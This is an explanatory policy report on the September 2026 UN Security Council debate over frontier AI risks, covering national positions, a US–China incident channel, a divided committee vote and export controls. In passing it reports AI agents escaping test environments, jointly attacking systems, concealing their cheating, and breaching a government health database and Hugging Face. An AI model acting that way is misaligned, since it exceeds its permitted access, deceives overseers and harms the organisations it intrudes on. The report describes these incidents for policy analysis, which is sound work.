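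The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) recounts how the Council had repeatedly debated AI and issued statements about it. Bengio had briefed the Council in September 2025, at a debate described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people.

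Countries without frontier developers had a more immediate reason to attend. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, jointly attacked other systems and disguised their cheating. He said a person who did the same would have committed crimes, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He called for licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to share incident reports, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

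He rejected the argument that companies are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Sam Altman partly agreed. He told the Council that OpenAI did not believe it was in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. This is hard to reconcile with the July statement OpenAI had endorsed, which said competition discouraged restraint. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week before the meeting.

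Both accounts of the race can be right, one about short pauses and the other about long ones. OpenAI's two-week pause in August showed that a company can stop briefly and survive. A company that paused for a year might lose its best staff and most of its customers, but none has tried it. Bengio himself asked for licences, which he would have little reason to do if he expected companies to stop when they should.

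Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked governments for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for officials and engineers to warn one another. This was much less than the international agency he and two colleagues had proposed in 2023. But he told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

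Dario Amodei, speaking by video, was more specific. He proposed three kinds of cooperation:

1. Narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems that let states assess what frontier models can do and verify one another's commitments.
3. Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a duty to notify other countries of serious incidents.

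His first proposal is the easiest to agree on and would change the least, since states have promised since the 1970s not to develop biological weapons by any method. A new ban would add something only if it also made governments regulate developers, for example by requiring developers to test whether their models help people make pathogens. The second proposal is much harder but more valuable, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no means of verification. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Amodei as promising that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, though the company would still decide how much was necessary.

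Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was breached in July, wanted companies to share full records of their agents' actions after an incident. Such a rule could have saved his company some days of uncertainty, because it had contained the intruding agents before anyone told it whose they were. He also warned against frightening people with images from science fiction, and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI. Licensing could make that imbalance worse, so he and Bengio drew rather different conclusions from the breach.

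### What governments told the Council

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the United Nations and build a global governance system, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He also said that developers should increase AI's capabilities no faster than people learn to understand and control the risks, which is close to the idea of pacing.

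Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the company leaders were warning that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports both remarks. The G20 cannot make binding rules, but the United States and China both belong to it.

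Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He accepted that countries should talk, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners.

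China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised his position as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. This position differs from that of the United States, but it has required no concessions from China so far. While the United States refuses any global body, China can support one in general terms without having to decide whether to allow foreign inspectors into its data centres.

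Russia's position was closer to the American one than its tone suggested. Its deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. He wanted international talks to be between governments and decided by consensus, which would let any one of them block an agreement.

### Why the United States refuses

The United States held this position before the incidents of 2026. In September 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control.

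In June the State Department proposed an alternative. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity and to seek "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to achieve this through partnerships among free-market economies. Such partnerships would give members a reason to buy American technology, but would not check whether it was safe.

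Trump himself argued for winning the race in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, although he promised to be very careful. He did not address how the size of the lead affects this argument. If the lead is large, the United States could slow down for some months and still be ahead. If it is as small as the 2.7% that Stanford's AI Index measured in March, a halt by one country would be risky, but an agreement that bound both countries would be more valuable.

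*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the views of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. This diplomatic isolation puts little pressure on Washington because a global body without the United States would have no authority over the three leading developers or most of the world's largest AI supercomputers.

### Countries that want more control

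On 21 September, two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a Future of Life Institute statement, lists the declaration among several signs of growing concern that week. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Earlier in the month, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines (*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, The Next Web, 2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

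Speeches and declarations create no legal duties, and almost any government can agree that people should stay in control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, welcomed the statements but asked every country to act. He wanted governments to require separate licences before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and keep companies that failed basic safety requirements out of their markets.

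The last of these is the only strong measure available to most of the 22 countries. Norway cannot license a training run in Texas, but it can ban the resulting model within its borders. If enough wealthy countries did this together, the companies would lose revenue, and the American government could not veto the decision. The countries would also lose access to the best models, including those that find flaws in their own software. Companies could still use unreleased models internally, so market pressure would work better on products than on research.

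### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Three days after the Security Council meeting, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, one result of a three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington. The two governments also planned to discuss AI's risks and benefits and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026). The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two countries' only previous official dialogue on AI was in Geneva in May 2024.

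The nearest precedent is a 1971 Soviet–American agreement that required each side to tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It was meant to stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it did not limit weapons or require inspections. AI makes the same mistake possible. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might reasonably assume the American government had sent them.

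Such a channel can pass on only what a government knows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's leaders took about eight weeks to understand what their agents were doing, so American officials could not have warned anyone during that time. A hotline would not help much unless the two governments made their companies report incidents quickly. Each government would also need to answer the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

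The agreement is still the only one on AI incidents between the two countries that lead in frontier development, and it fits American policy because it creates no authority above either country. MIRI's draft treaty suggests a hotline as one of the first steps towards a ban. Trump opposes even limits much weaker than a ban, but he could accept a hotline because it commits him to nothing further.

### The committee vote of 25 November

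The UN's members were far from agreeing even on talks in November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Supporters made up 58% of those who voted for or against, but only about 41% of the UN's members. The UN had set up the panel and the Global Dialogue the year before without a vote.

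Russia introduced the draft. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. It would not create an inspectorate or limit any kind of research. Such resolutions do not bind states, even after the full Assembly adopts them.

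The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote proved that the draft lacked consensus. Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work.

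The 57 votes do not show opposition to regulating AI. Norway, which had helped lead the declaration on human control two months earlier, was among them, and the EU has stricter rules on frontier models than the United States. The American vote is not very informative either. On the same day, the United States opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. That text passed by 179 votes to three.

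Some developing countries were also concerned about whether they could take part. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful role in making AI and writing the rules for it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate properly in the next Global Dialogue. A collective body could formally represent every state even if many lacked the staff to follow its work.

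### Controls imposed by single states

While diplomats argued about the UN's role, US export controls had already stopped the whole world from using two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both were unavailable for 18 days after the Commerce Department imposed the controls in June, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser wanted the government to have options between those extremes.

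The episode weakens the claim that nobody can halt a frontier model once a company is selling it. It also shows that the American government objects more to foreign control of AI than to control in general. Hospitals and software companies abroad lost access to the models through a decision their governments had no part in. Supporters of a collective body can fairly point out that one country already exercises international control of AI in this sense.

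American states have acted more openly. The sponsors of three state safety laws responded to the July breach with a joint appeal, but their laws rely mostly on disclosure, so reporting an incident to state officials would not stop the next test. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, preferring federal rules, but has since moved towards the states' position. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it wanted mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities and would continue to support state legislation until Congress acted.

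### What the public wants

According to polls that Hendrix reported, most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but this does not show that they want a treaty or an international agency. They may want Congress to act, blame the companies, or distrust the UN even more than Congress or the companies. The Change Research poll in April came closer to measuring support for international regulation because it asked voters to accept the risk of falling behind China, but they were choosing stricter American rules, not an international body that would include China.

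There is some evidence of support for international rules. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that about three-quarters of respondents thought international laws should regulate AI. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they might answer differently if asked whether Chinese inspectors should be allowed into American data centres, or whether an agency in Geneva should be able to delay a medical model.

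People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The American government is resisting global regulation even though its public is among the more nervous, while many of the governments that voted for a larger UN role in November represent people who may mainly want a share of the technology.
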